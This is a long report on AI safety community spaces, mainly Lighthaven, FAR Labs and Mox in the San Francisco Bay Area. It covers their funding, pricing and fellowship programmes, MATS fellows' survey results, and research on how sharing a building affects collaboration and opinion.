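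MATS was Lighthaven's most important fellowship customer before moving to its own office. MATS surveyed its fellows about working and living on the campus.

### The buildings and their prices

In its booking announcement, Lightcone Infrastructure listed seven buildings, including a guesthouse a block away. They have 34 bedrooms, plus four small rooms usable as bedrooms or meeting rooms. The campus also has offices, session rooms for up to 60 people, a gym, gardens and an outdoor bar.

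Lightcone initially charged roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. Its usual caterer charged another $20 to $50 per meal. Groups whose work Lightcone thought would improve the world could get a large discount or pay nothing. Customers whose only alternatives were much more expensive might pay more than the listed price.

Lightcone later used a more formal method with organisations it already knew. The organiser named the most it would pay for Lighthaven before preferring the next-best venue. Lightcone estimated its own cost for the event and charged halfway between the two figures. If Lighthaven was worth $80,000 to the organiser and the event cost Lightcone $40,000, the price was $60,000 and each side gained $20,000. On average, organisers put the value at about twice Lightcone's cost, as in this example, so each dollar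 of revenue corresponded to about $1.33 of value to organisers.

In its appeal for donations at the end of 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure applied this ratio to the $3.1 million it expected from events that year and estimated their value at about $4.12 million, more than the campus cost to run. The true value could be higher, because organisers could lower their price by naming a low figure. But the ratio comes from groups that already had a relationship with Lightcone, and other customers may value the campus less. The ratio also measures only what the venue is worth to the people who book it, so Habryka's old worry about the Lightcone Offices applies too.

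### Who covers the gap

Lighthaven earns most of what it costs, and donations cover the rest. Lightcone's figures for 2025 were roughly as follows:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1 million of interest | $3.6 million |
| Lighthaven's revenue | $3.2 million |
| Shortfall at Lighthaven | $0.4 million |
| Net cost of LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Interest on Lighthaven put off from 2024 | $1.0 million |
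| Total that donations had to cover | $3.1 million |

Without the interest, the campus would have made about $600,000. Lightcone has applied for an exemption from its property tax of around $300,000 a year. If the application succeeds, it expects a refund of the tax it paid in the meantime, which would nearly close the gap for 2025. Lightcone describes the campus as roughly breaking even, which is fair for a single year but leaves out the interest payment it had put off. With both interest payments, Lighthaven used $1.4 million of the year's donations, or 45%.

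Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and hoped to raise $3 million. When it asked for funding, it had less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka expected to close the organisation and start selling the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million. People were still living at Lighthaven in July 2026, so it evidently stayed open through the first half of the year. But a fellowship that books the campus months ahead takes on some of the risk that it will close.

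Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the other hubs, was Lightcone's biggest donor in 2022 but no longer makes grants to it. Habryka believes the funder has some kind of blacklist. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who used to assess Lightcone, wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, had withdrawn from this broad area before his team decided whether to continue funding Lightcone. Rose thinks LessWrong has been strongly positive for AI safety, but he has no strong view of Lightcone's other projects, so his praise is little help in judging the campus.

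That leaves private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives some of his money. Tallinn and an affiliated organisation also provided $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. They treated part of this as an advance on future gifts, so Tallinn gives Lightcone only half of what the fund recommends until he has withheld $1.29 million. He is both lender and donor, which gives him a lot of influence over the campus. The arrangement also let Lightcone put off a year's interest, whereas commercial lenders offered it poor terms for a much smaller loan on the house next door.

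### MATS moves in, and out again

MATS moved onto the campus in stages. In summer 2023 it had 60 fellows, 50 of them in Berkeley, and most worked in an office next to Constellation, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues. Some of them slept in one of Lighthaven's buildings. The next cohort, from January to March 2024, was the first to use the whole campus for both work and housing. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues count 63 fellows, five of them fully remote. The other 58 were in Berkeley for at least part of the programme. The campus had no more than 38 bedrooms, so many fellows must have shared a room or lived elsewhere.

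By summer 2024 MATS had about 90 fellows, according to its profile of one of them, *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. In 2025 it booked Lighthaven for five months, about the length of its two ten-week programmes, and paid around $1.2 million. This was more than a third of the campus's revenue, but only about $8,000 a day. For a cohort of 60 to 90 people, that is roughly $90 to $130 per person per day, near the bottom of the original price range. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that almost every other programme brought in more per day. Lightcone expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026 even without MATS, and by more in the long run.

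MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in *Summer 2026*, its largest programme so far. Lighthaven could not have housed that many fellows without putting at least three in most bedrooms, which may be one reason MATS left. MATS's autumn cohort started on 28 September 2026 in London and at what MATS calls "our Berkeley office". Fellows still get housing and meals, so MATS has kept much of the residential model, but they no longer live on a campus that Lightcone runs and fills with its own guests.

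### What the fellows reported

Of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, 56 (89%) answered MATS's final survey. Some may have been reluctant to complain, because MATS also chose who could stay for an extension.

MATS had worried that fellows living and working in the same place would overwork, and that a former hotel would feel too informal. Most fellows didn't share these concerns by the end. Forty-four felt their work-life balance was right, while eight thought they had worked too much and four too little. Forty-seven liked the mix of cosy and professional, and eight would have preferred a more professional office. One fellow enjoyed having people around so often but sometimes found it "a little bit much".

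Mentors had more complaints. One had to meet fellows on a couch in a public area because there weren't enough meeting rooms. Another got less done than at Constellation, mainly because people kept interrupting. A third found the campus very comfortable for informal conversation but not great for work. MATS replied that it would have arranged private rooms if the mentors had raised the problem during the programme.

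The typical fellow thought the office provided a significant part of the programme's value. Former fellows had said much the same of the ordinary offices MATS used before, so the survey provides no evidence that Lighthaven was better. It can't rule this out either, because fellows judged the office's importance relative to the rest of the programme, which MATS believes had improved too. Many fellows had also never worked in an office before.

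Other people mattered more to MATS fellows than the building did. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of fellows, and about 31% chose their peers. Fellows would have had the same peers in a rented office, though they might not have eaten breakfast together.

#### Did living there bring more contacts?

MATS asked fellows before and after the programme how many AI safety professionals they would feel comfortable asking for advice, and how many people they could approach about a joint project. In the winter cohort, the median fellow gained five of each. The earlier summer cohort, most of whom worked next to Constellation, did almost as well, with a typical gain of 4.5 professional contacts and an average gain of five potential collaborators, according to Rocket and colleagues.

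The residential cohort therefore gained hardly any more contacts, although its programme lasted ten weeks and the summer one only eight. The comparison is crude because the cohorts had different members, some summer fellows slept at Lighthaven too, and being next door to Constellation may have made up for the lack of shared housing. A close friend and a useful acquaintance also each count as one contact, so living together could well make a few friendships much stronger without increasing the number of contacts.

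Fellows who took part remotely made fewer contacts, though there were only five of them. People on the campus didn't automatically meet everyone either. One fellow was grateful for the randomly assigned discussion groups, which introduced them to people in their cohort they would otherwise have missed.

Fellows rated EA Global highest among networking events. It was held away from Lighthaven, and many of them attended while it was in the Bay Area. They were less happy with a lunch at FAR Labs, where there were too many MATS fellows per office member. Going where outsiders outnumber fellows seems to be a good way to meet people beyond the cohort, and a campus full of fellows is badly suited to that.

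### Meals, evenings and other guests

Fellows who share an office already eat lunch together. MATS also pays for dinner on weekdays, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Fellows who live on site don't have to leave early to commute home. In the winter cohort, fellows organised music and film nights, role-playing games and an origami evening. MATS held three evening socials open to the wider community, and the research group AI Impacts hosted a dinner on the campus.

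Housing also makes it easier to accept a place. A fellow from abroad doesn't have to find a ten-week lease in Berkeley. When MATS asked former fellows for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, the average was $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 it then chose. Some said this was partly because housing, office space and food were free. These fellows had already attended and liked the programme, so others might have needed more.

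People outside the fellowship also use the campus. During the winter cohort, MATS shared it with Lightcone's staff and a few independent researchers. LessOnline, Lightcone's yearly gathering for bloggers, had over 600 guests in 2025, including Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, another well-known rationalist writer. In November 2025, 41 people lived at Lighthaven for Inkhaven, a Lightcone residency where everyone had to publish a blog post every day.

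According to Lightcone Infrastructure, LessOnline led the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to decide that he was a rationalist, though he was already close to the community, so this may have been a small change. Fellows probably had less exposure to these events than the guest lists suggest, because a programme that fills the campus leaves little room for a conference. However, Lightcone did fit one major unrelated conference into Inkhaven's month.

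### Depending on one network

A fellow who lives on site may get their work, housing, meals and most of their company from one programme. If they argue with a mentor, they might see that mentor again at dinner. Leaving the programme early would also mean finding somewhere else to live at short notice in an expensive city.

MATS knew that some fellows hid problems from their mentors because mentors' opinions affected whether fellows could stay on. It therefore gave fellows a community manager to talk to about conflicts and stress, and tried to keep these conversations from the people who assessed them. Two thirds of the winter cohort met the manager only once, while a few went often and benefited a lot. This is a sensible safeguard, but a fellow with a complaint about MATS itself would still be taking it to MATS.

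Habryka, whose organisation runs the campus, has also long been one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund. Of the winter fellows, 42 applied to that fund to pay for their extension, and 30 succeeded. Nothing suggests that he favoured anyone who had stayed at the campus, and he may not have handled their applications. But a fellow who was unhappy with the campus could reasonably have wondered whether to say so.

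The Survival and Flourishing Fund limits favouritism by keeping its evaluators out of decisions about their friends. About half of them usually have to sit out decisions about Lightcone, which gives some idea of how closely people in this field know each other.

A ten-week stay limits the danger of dependence, since most fellows have a life elsewhere to return to. The danger is greater for those who remain in Berkeley afterwards, take a job through someone they met at dinner and move in with other fellows. Their dependence may start on the campus.

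### The New York Times and the charge of religion

On 4 August 2025 the New York Times published "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", an article by Cade Metz about Lighthaven and the Secular Solstice, a rationalist winter celebration. Eight days later ZMD, one of Metz's critics, interviewed him. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD told Metz that he had pushed the comparison with religion too hard for a news story, and objected to a passage that described rationalists in near-religious terms.

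The comparison has some basis. The Solstice is a ritual, and a community that eats together, reads the same authors and expects a catastrophe will remind many people of a church. But outside organisations put on almost all of the events at Lighthaven in 2025, so the comparison doesn't fit most of what happens there. It also doesn't show whether a fellow who stays for ten weeks comes to believe anything new.

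### A rationalist venue with effective altruist customers

Lighthaven belongs to the rationalist side of the field. Lightcone describes itself as a leader of the rationality, AI safety and existential risk communities, without mentioning effective altruism. Its money now comes mostly from customers and private donors, while Constellation and LISA got most of their known grants from a funder with roots in effective altruism.

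The two movements still meet there often. The booking announcement appeared on the EA Forum with a recommendation from the head of people operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave Lightcone a grant in 2025. Like Astra, MATS recruits through the effective altruism movement, and its listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* appears on an effective altruism website.

One reader of the announcement asked whether Lighthaven was morally different from Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an effective altruism charity had been widely criticised for buying to host conferences. Another thought Lightcone had benefited from being open about its plans early. A third noted that Lightcone had recently been critical of effective altruism but was evidently happy to do business with parts of it.

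A Lightcone employee confirmed that Lightcone Infrastructure would rent to anyone on mutually agreeable terms, whatever their worldview, and that shared views mostly affected which events it subsidised. An effective altruist group can therefore book the campus like anyone else, though groups that Lightcone agrees with may pay less.

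## FAR Labs in Berkeley and Mox in San Francisco

FAR Labs and Mox charge their regular users, and both say more about their membership terms than Constellation does. Neither office relies on fees alone. FAR Labs has received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy. Mox also asked Open Philanthropy for funding, apparently without success, and has relied on rent, other donors and its parent organisation.

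### FAR Labs and its parent

FAR.AI is a nonprofit, founded in 2022, that studies how AI systems fail, for example under deliberate attack. Most of the first 30 or so members of FAR Labs belonged to four organisations, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. FAR.AI then invited applications from one to three more organisations and a handful of individuals, aiming for 40 to 50 members. The office had a little over 40 people at the end of 2025, about as many as planned.

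Members must be working on AI safety or related work, such as advocacy or fundraising for the field. FAR.AI wanted to welcome many viewpoints, but it gives organisations priority over individuals. This lets managers fill several desks with one decision, but makes it harder for independent researchers to get in.

FAR.AI lets visitors work at FAR Labs free for up to four weeks. It sets the price of longer memberships to cover operating costs but doesn't publish it. Members get lunch and dinner every day and can book an event space for 50 people.

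When FAR.AI announced the office, it planned to pay the daily costs from members' dues and use grants for visitors, workshops and programmes. It said the office broke even or made a slight loss, and that it wanted members to support the space fully. Open Philanthropy first gave $280,000 for the office, probably in March 2023. In 2024 it recommended another $1.7 million over three years, according to Good Ventures. These grants suggest that members have not fully supported the space.

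The second grant comes to about $14,000 a year for each of 40 members, roughly what the Lightcone Offices cost in total for each regular user. That seems more than visitors and workshops would need, especially since Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI a separate $1.8 million in April 2024 for events, outreach and other programmes. Some of the money may have gone on furniture or building work. But members probably pay well below the full cost of their desks, even if their dues cover what FAR.AI counts as operating costs.

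FAR.AI also makes grants, using $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated, so a member of FAR Labs could benefit from meeting one of those experts at the office. There is no sign that FAR.AI has favoured its tenants, though. The four grants it lists went to university researchers, three in the United States and one in Zurich.

FAR Labs seems to have had less to do with fellowships than the other hubs. MATS fellows came for a lunch, and the office hosted an evening on AI safety funding with Ai Salon, which runs small discussion groups. The four free weeks are too short for a typical fellowship, so someone would have to pay for a fellow to stay longer. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced its own programmes for at least 20 fellows and interns a year, but did not say whether they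 would work at FAR Labs.

### The application for Mox

Mox started with a funding application, Manifund's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), dated 7 January. It proposed an office for people from effective altruism, AI safety, technology start-ups and research. The founders admired the Berkeley hubs but wanted to be in San Francisco, near Anthropic, OpenAI and start-up investors. They published the application for Open Philanthropy's capacity building team and invited others to read it too.

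The founders had already found a building at 1680 Mission Street, where Solaris AI had run a coworking space for AI start-ups on two floors in 2024. Solaris made a profit but left because it didn't think the business could grow enough to attract venture capital. Manifund, which runs Mox, negotiated a one-year lease and took over furnishings and fittings worth perhaps $100,000 to $200,000.

Mox opened that February, before any outside donor had paid for it. Manifund put in $300,000, and about six weeks later Mox had enough money left for two months. Austin Chen, in *Mox, a coworking & events space in SF*, later reported $250,000 from a donor called Craig and $60,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund. By early 2026, Mox had received roughly the following, according to Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF*:

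| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manifund | $500,000 |
| Craig Falls and the EA Infrastructure Fund | $300,000 |
| Members, tenants, programmes and events | $600,000 |

Mox says in another version of the same appeal that it raised $550,000 in 2025, though that total may not include some of Manifund's money. Open Philanthropy had not answered when the first outside grants arrived, and Mox didn't list it among its funders a year later. One reader of the 2026 appeal asked why Coefficient Giving wasn't paying for the whole project.

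Chen also tried less common ways of raising money. He offered donors "impact certificates", which give them a share of the credit for whatever Mox achieves. Donors might one day sell these certificates to other donors. He valued Mox at $8 million for this purpose, so $250,000 would buy about 3% of the credit. Mox also drafted a pitch for $1 million of investment, but its later figures include no such income.

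Mox's 2026 appeal went better, passing $100,000 on 13 March and reaching its $450,000 target three days later. Even if the total includes a $100,000 matching gift, at least $250,000 arrived in those three days, so one or a few large donors probably gave most of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later added $20,000.

### What opened and what it costs

Mox started on two floors and expanded to all four within a year, although it had closed the first floor for renovation. An early plan to house about 100 people on the second floor would have cost $600,000 to build. That floor now has desks and a podcasting room. In early 2026 Mox had 183 active members and 15 private offices. On a typical day 50 to 80 people came in, well short of the 100 to 200 in the application, if the founders meant daily users.

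In spring 2025, about 40 Mox members paid a total of $8,000 a month, or $200 each on average. One member mentioned paying $280. Mox has since advertised dedicated desks for $800 a month and four-person offices from $3,200, with thirty days' notice. It expects about $490,000 from memberships in 2026, which would be roughly $220 a month for each of its 183 members, so most must pay much less than the price of a dedicated desk.

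Private offices should bring in another $490,000. If all 15 paid at least $3,200 a month, they would bring in at least $576,000 a year, so some tenants may be getting a discount, or some offices may be smaller or empty for part of the year. A discount would be consistent with Mox's policy of choosing tenants by fit. Programmes should contribute $280,000 and events $140,000, so Mox depends on events far less than Lighthaven does.

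Mox believes that it costs less per member than Constellation, Lighthaven or LISA. It spends $130,000 a month, or about $8,500 a year per member, compared with $10,000 per researcher in LISA's most basic budget. But many Mox members come in only occasionally, and the cost per person present on a typical day is between $19,500 and $31,000 a year. Part of this pays for hundreds of events that also serve people who aren't members, so Mox may still be good value.

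#### Being near the AI companies

Mox has attracted members from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic research scholars previewed an unpublished paper there. Chen's early list of notable visitors also included researchers from both companies. He warned, however, that taking part could mean anything from bringing a team to work there to playing Magic: the Gathering.

Joel Becker, who works at METR and lives with Chen and with Rachel Shu, Mox's director, thought Mox was missing some obvious opportunities, such as happy hours with staff from the big AI companies. Chen agreed, and blamed a shortage of staff who knew that scene, some plain mistakes, and the time his team spent on "random opportunities to pay our bills", such as leasing offices to technology start-ups. The need to cover its bills therefore made it harder for Mox to do what it had moved to San Francisco to do.

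Becker and Chen both wanted Constellation to move to San Francisco, where Becker expected it to become the main centre for safety work. After talking with people at Constellation, Chen didn't expect it to move soon, if ever.

### Fellowships at Mox

Mox hosted five residencies in its first year:

| Programme | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning | 30 fellows | AI tools that help people reason |
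| PIBBSS Fellowship 2025 | 17 fellows | AI safety research across disciplines |
| Seldon Lab, first batch | 4 start-ups | Infrastructure for AI safety |
| Seldon Lab, second batch | 6 start-ups | Infrastructure for AI safety |
| Frame Fellowship | 8 or 12 video makers | Explaining AI safety to the public |

Mox gives both numbers for Frame in different versions of its appeal. Seldon's second batch was still in the building in early 2026, and Mox expected to host returning programmes and three to seven new fellowships and workshops during the year.

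These programmes get desks, meals, event space and technical help. Finn Metz of Seldon said the biggest benefit was getting started quickly in San Francisco, when Berkeley would have been the easy choice. Frame depended more on Mox, because its founder developed it there with help from Mox and Manifund. By his rough estimate, changing careers, running events and starting the fellowship would have been at least three to five times as hard without Mox.

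Mox also wants to bring independent researchers and other specialists from abroad on J-1 visas, which the United States grants for cultural exchange. It says it can meet the government's requirements for running such a programme and that many other organisations can't. A visa could help a foreign researcher without an American employer much more than a cheap desk would.

### Grants and fees compared

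In theory, a grant lets an office admit people who can't pay, but gives the funder power over it. An office that relies on fees has to satisfy its members, and will tend to fill up with people who have a salary or a sponsor. FAR Labs and Mox both take grants and fees, so they are an imperfect test of this theory, but some of their choices are still informative.

Much of the free access at both offices goes to people who already have an employer. At Mox, 144 people use the guest programme, which gives free entry to staff of 19 partner organisations, including Redwood Research and MATS. Individuals apply through their organisation, although Mox also invites out-of-town visitors who work on AI safety to get in touch. FAR Labs gives its free weeks to visitors. An independent researcher who lives nearby and has just run out of money gets little from either arrangement.

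Such a person could still attend free events, such as an AI Safety Coworking Day at Mox where visitors could talk to Chen and staff from two other organisations. Someone with modest savings could also afford the $200 monthly membership fee. But Mox planned to spend $150,000 subsidising people and organisations only if it raised $1.2 million, and it had raised $450,000 by mid-March.

Fees have had some effect on who works at Mox. In 2025 Chen warned that, without grants, Mox would look for customers who could pay well rather than those who shared its mission. Mox then got some grants but still spent time finding start-up tenants. One tenant was Pantograph, which is building "a preschool for robots". Pantograph's founder, who had previously attended the start-up programme Y Combinator, thought Mox was better for a young company. But Mox had planned from the beginning to include start-ups, so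 it might have welcomed Pantograph even with a much larger grant.

The most controversial tenant Mox considered was Epoch AI, which Chen had talked to about moving its offices there. Chris Leong, who had donated $26 to Mox, objected after former Epoch staff founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. He argued that safety researchers might let slip something useful for making AI more capable, and that people from Epoch could use it against the researchers' interests. Both organisations went elsewhere. Chen's answer was about his own beliefs, and he didn't mention rent. He said he would have been happy to work with them and described Mox as "not very doom-y".

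Paying members seem to have limited influence over Mox. It plans to fund building improvements from donations every year, including phone booths and other changes that members need, so a donor still has to agree to anything expensive. Members can leave at a month's notice, which puts more pressure on Mox than a complaint would.

Funders' power is harder to judge. Neither office has reported that a donor influenced its choice of members. FAR Labs probably has the most to lose when its three-year grant ends around 2027, unless FAR.AI's other funders are willing to pay for an office. Until then, it can plan further ahead than Mox, which had only a few months of reserves in early 2026 and could lose much of its rental income within weeks.

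Fellows notice the fees less than independent researchers do, because the programme usually pays for their desks. The fees mainly affect which programmes can afford to come. An established fellowship can pay Mox from its own grant, while a new one first needs a donor or a host willing to help start it, as Mox did with Frame.

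## How sharing a building affects fellows' contacts and opinions

Donors and tenants pay for hubs partly because they expect people who share a building to meet, help each other and perhaps change their minds. No hub appears to have tested this experimentally. Comparing fellows with outsiders would be misleading because fellows chose to come and were selected by the programmes. The best evidence comes from other workplaces where people had little say over their neighbours.

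### Startups in a coworking space

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied one of the largest coworking spaces for technology startups in the United States, where 251 startups rented an office between August 2014 and January 2017. The managers filled vacant offices from a waiting list, so startups could not easily pick their neighbours. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of startups at different distances and found that neighbours were no more alike than other pairs.

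The researchers measured influence through the software behind each startup's website, such as tools for tracking errors or visitors. For each pair of startups on the same floor, they recorded whether one adopted a tool that the other already used. Adoption was 2.5 percentage points more likely if the two offices were within 20 metres' walk, or about two doors apart. Startups further apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than startups on different floors did.

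Startups 21 to 30 metres apart also influenced each other if the shortest route between them went through a kitchen or other common area. NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, gives an increase of more than four percentage points for these pairs.

Being close raised the probability of adopting a neighbour's tool by 3.7 percentage points for pairs of startups with different industries and customers, compared with about 1.4 points for pairs in the same market. Choosing an error tracker is a much smaller decision than choosing a research agenda, so the study is better evidence of how far advice spreads in a building than of how much it changes people.

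### Scientists moved by asbestos removal

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) follows scientists on the Jussieu campus in Paris, where the university had to remove asbestos from its buildings. From 1997, a public body separate from the university moved labs in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice. The moves gave some labs new neighbours and separated others from old ones. The study uses 39,527 publications to compare each pair of labs with the same pair in earlier years.

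Labs that ended up in the same building became 3.5 times more likely to write a paper together in a given year. Collaboration between any two labs was rare, so this was an increase of about 1.5 percentage points, or one or two more collaborating pairs a year among every 100 pairs of new neighbours. Joint papers did not increase until at least two years after the move. Some of that delay was presumably the time it takes to finish and publish a paper.

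The increase came mainly from labs that had worked on different topics. Labs with similar interests probably knew each other already from conferences and journals. When the moves separated two labs, Catalini found no clear effect on how often they collaborated.

In the same study, pairs of labs that shared a building before the moves were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than other pairs. During the moves, when labs had little say in where they went, the difference fell to 14% and could have been due to chance. Much of the original difference probably arose because labs had settled near people they wanted to work with. Hubs choose members partly by fit, so a high number of joint papers within a hub could also reflect who was chosen rather than the effect of sharing an office.

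Catalini also found some evidence that scientists changed what they thought about. After two years or more, new neighbours cited more of the same literature, even in papers they had not written together. Labs that the moves had separated gradually cited less of the same literature.

### Brief meetings at Harvard

A shorter encounter can also lead to joint work, as Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) found in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They invited researchers at Harvard and its hospitals to apply for medical imaging grants. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, where the organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, the people in each room took turns presenting their ideas on posters and walking around to talk to the others.

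In the following weeks, 0.28% of the pairs who had shared a room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of other pairs. This 75% increase was only just statistically significant and amounts to roughly eight extra pairs over the three evenings. All participants also received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, but reading about a possible collaborator was evidently less likely to lead to a joint application than meeting them.

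Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, used electronic badges to record who talked to whom at the events and followed the participants' publications for six years. Pairs who had talked and shared some interests wrote 1.2 more papers together. But talking led pairs from the same field to write about one fewer paper together and cite each other less. The researchers suggest that people in the same field may have seen each other as competitors.

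In the short term, by contrast, joint grant applications had increased especially among researchers in the same clinical area. A common background probably helps two people write an application in a month, but over several years it matters more that each knows something the other doesn't.

### Open offices with less conversation

Putting people closer together does not always make them talk more. Bernstein and Turban (2018), in *The impact of the ‘open’ workspace on human collaboration*, followed employees at two large companies that replaced cubicles with open desks to encourage conversation. The employees wore badges that detected when two people were facing each other and talking.

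| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Employees studied | 52 | 100 |
| Time measured before and after | 3 weeks each | 8 weeks each |
| Change in face-to-face time | Down 72% | Down 67 to 71% |
| Change in emails between participants | Up 56% (sent) | Up 22 to 50% |

At the first company, face-to-face time fell from 5.8 hours per person per day to 1.7. Neither company had a comparison group that kept its cubicles, so other changes may have contributed, but the results were similar in both.

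These employees already shared a floor before the walls were removed, so the study is a reason for caution about office layout but provides little evidence on whether different organisations should share an office. Hubs need quiet rooms as well as kitchens. A fellow who has doubts about a mentor's project may keep quiet if twenty people can hear the conversation. Mentors at Lighthaven complained about interruptions and a shortage of meeting rooms, which suggests that a very sociable campus can also lack quiet space.

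### What applies to a stay of three to six months

A few months is long enough for fellows to meet people, but probably too short to see most of the research that might follow. At Harvard, one evening led to extra applications within weeks, while in Paris extra papers took at least two years. AI safety researchers often publish faster than laboratory scientists, and many fellows get a mentor and a project soon after they arrive, so they may well finish a paper before they leave. But the programme arranged that collaboration and could have done so without a shared building. Papers with people from elsewhere in the building would mostly appear after the fellows leave.

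Fellows can continue these relationships from a distance. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, argues that being near each other matters a lot when people are starting and strengthening a relationship, but much less afterwards. AI 2027 came out a year after the Astra Fellowship where its authors had started working together. It is still unclear whether five months is usually enough to build a lasting relationship, because many of the Paris labs were neighbours for years.

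Opinions may change more slowly than contacts, and the changes may not last as long. If fellows' opinions changed the way the Paris labs' reading did, a fellow who went home after five months would keep some contacts but would probably not think very differently. The effect on fellows could be bigger, though, because many are new to the field and have less settled opinions than the head of an established lab. Those who take a job in Berkeley afterwards also spend much longer around the same people.

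### How fellows make contacts

Chance meetings depend a lot on where someone sits. Constellation advertises access to more than 300 weekly visitors, but if influence fades with distance as quickly as it did among the startups, a fellow will mostly learn from people at nearby desks and in the kitchen. Roche and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1950 study of a housing development by Festinger and others, in which distances of only 22 to 88 feet (7 to 27 metres) made a major difference to who became friends. Seating all of a programme's fellows together therefore helps them get to know each other but makes it harder for them to meet anyone else.

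Introductions make useful meetings depend less on luck. The Harvard event was more like an organised introduction than a chance meeting, because everyone came prepared to explain their work and what they needed. A research manager at a hub can arrange similar introductions for fellows. Lane and colleagues' results suggest introducing people who share an interest but have different training. Someone studying deception in AI models might benefit more from meeting a lawyer who works on liability than from meeting another engineer with the same project. But the manager has to know both people and think the meeting worthwhile, so fellows with unfamiliar ideas may get fewer useful introductions.

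A contact can later become a reference, which is especially useful for fellows without a well-known university or company on their CV. This also gives fellows a reason not to contradict people who might later be their references. A mentor may welcome disagreement, but a new fellow has no way of knowing that.

Shared meals bring together people who have no work reason to meet. At the startup hub, a lunch every Friday drew about 250 people, and staff recorded their order of arrival. Startups within 20 metres of each other went to more of the same lunches and were more likely to arrive within five places of each other in the queue. Neighbours who differed were less likely to arrive together, though this result was weak. But when startups that differed attended the same lunches, they were more likely to adopt each other's software.

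People who choose their own seats may therefore sit with those from whom they have least to learn. The lunches are weaker evidence than the office assignments, because startups chose whether to attend and more curious founders may have gone more often. AI safety hubs serve lunch far more often than once a week, so a fellow who stays for five months could have about 100 lunches there. A fellow who spends most of them with the same few people from the cohort may gain little from sharing a building with the other members. Hosts can influence this with little effort by planning the seating, as LISA did at a dinner for visiting fellows.

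### How opinions could change

Fellows also learn which questions experienced people consider worth asking. Catalini gives the example of the economist Robert Solow, who had expected a career in statistics and econometrics. His office was near that of Paul Samuelson, another future Nobel laureate. After talking to Samuelson regularly, Solow found it "impossible not to find my interests moving toward more straight economics".

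A fellow might notice that senior people spend ten minutes of lunch criticizing one proposal in detail and give another only a polite nod. That muted reaction can save the fellow a lot of time if the senior people know that somebody has already tried the second idea and failed. It can also discourage good work if they are dismissing something they don't understand. A newcomer often can't tell which is the case.

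Estimates of risk are even harder to check. Suppose a fellow arrives thinking there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, then meets ten researchers who all say about 30%. Their agreement is a good reason to move towards 30% if they worked out their estimates separately, but much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same argument or picked up the number from one another.

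Ten colleagues who have talked about AI together for years may provide only about as much information as two strangers. If *n* people's errors have the same variance, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) people with independent errors. With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Conversation can still improve everyone's estimate by exposing mistakes, but it also makes their remaining mistakes more alike.

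Fellows can change what they say without changing what they believe. A fellow might give a high estimate because a low one seems to invite an argument, or avoid the subject because an interview is coming up. Habryka suspected something similar in Berkeley. An anonymous survey would be a better guide to fellows' beliefs than their conversations at lunch.

### What the hubs' own evidence is worth

The hubs mostly rely on testimonials as evidence of these effects. Constellation tells donors about changes of research direction, and in its published testimonials, members credit lunches with shaping how they think about the future of AI. There is no particular reason to think these accounts are dishonest, and they fit the research on other workplaces.

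Hubs choose which testimonials to publish, so testimonials are weak evidence of how often sharing a building changes fellows' contacts or opinions. Hundreds of people pass through Constellation in a year, and a hub could fill a page with enthusiastic quotes whether most of them benefited greatly or only a few did. People who write testimonials also have to guess what they would have done elsewhere. A researcher who changed topic at a hub might have made the same change at a university after reading the same papers. Changing direction is also not always an improvement, but people rarely describe their own changes as mistakes.

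Pace's interviews with members before the Lightcone Offices closed are the closest substitute for interviews with former members. But Pace worked for the hub, which was about to close, so members may have emphasised what they would lose. MATS's surveys compared fellows' contacts before and after the programme, but did not include applicants who did not get a place. No hub appears to have published a count of joint papers or an independent survey of its members' beliefs.

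Researchers could collect some of this data fairly easily because most AI safety papers are public. Someone with a hub's old membership lists could check which members started publishing together after they met there, leaving out papers by fellows and their assigned mentors. The closure of the Lightcone Offices in March 2023 separated many people at once for reasons unrelated to their individual projects. If those people kept working together at the usual rate, this would support Catalini's finding that collaborations survive a separation. It would still be hard to know how many of their collaborations began because of the office.

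A hub could get better evidence by assigning some fellows' desks by lottery. After six months, it could ask each fellow whom they had worked with, whose advice they had sought and how their estimates of risk had changed. If fellows' opinions had moved towards those of the people seated near them, the seating would be the most likely reason. This would not measure the effect of the whole building, but it would cost almost nothing and every fellow would still have a desk.

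### Deference and uniform opinion

Deferring to someone means adopting their view because they hold it, without assessing the reasons for it. Everyone does this to some extent, and it is often sensible. Critics of the hubs worry that people in a dense community can defer too much, so that many repeat an opinion that only a few have examined.

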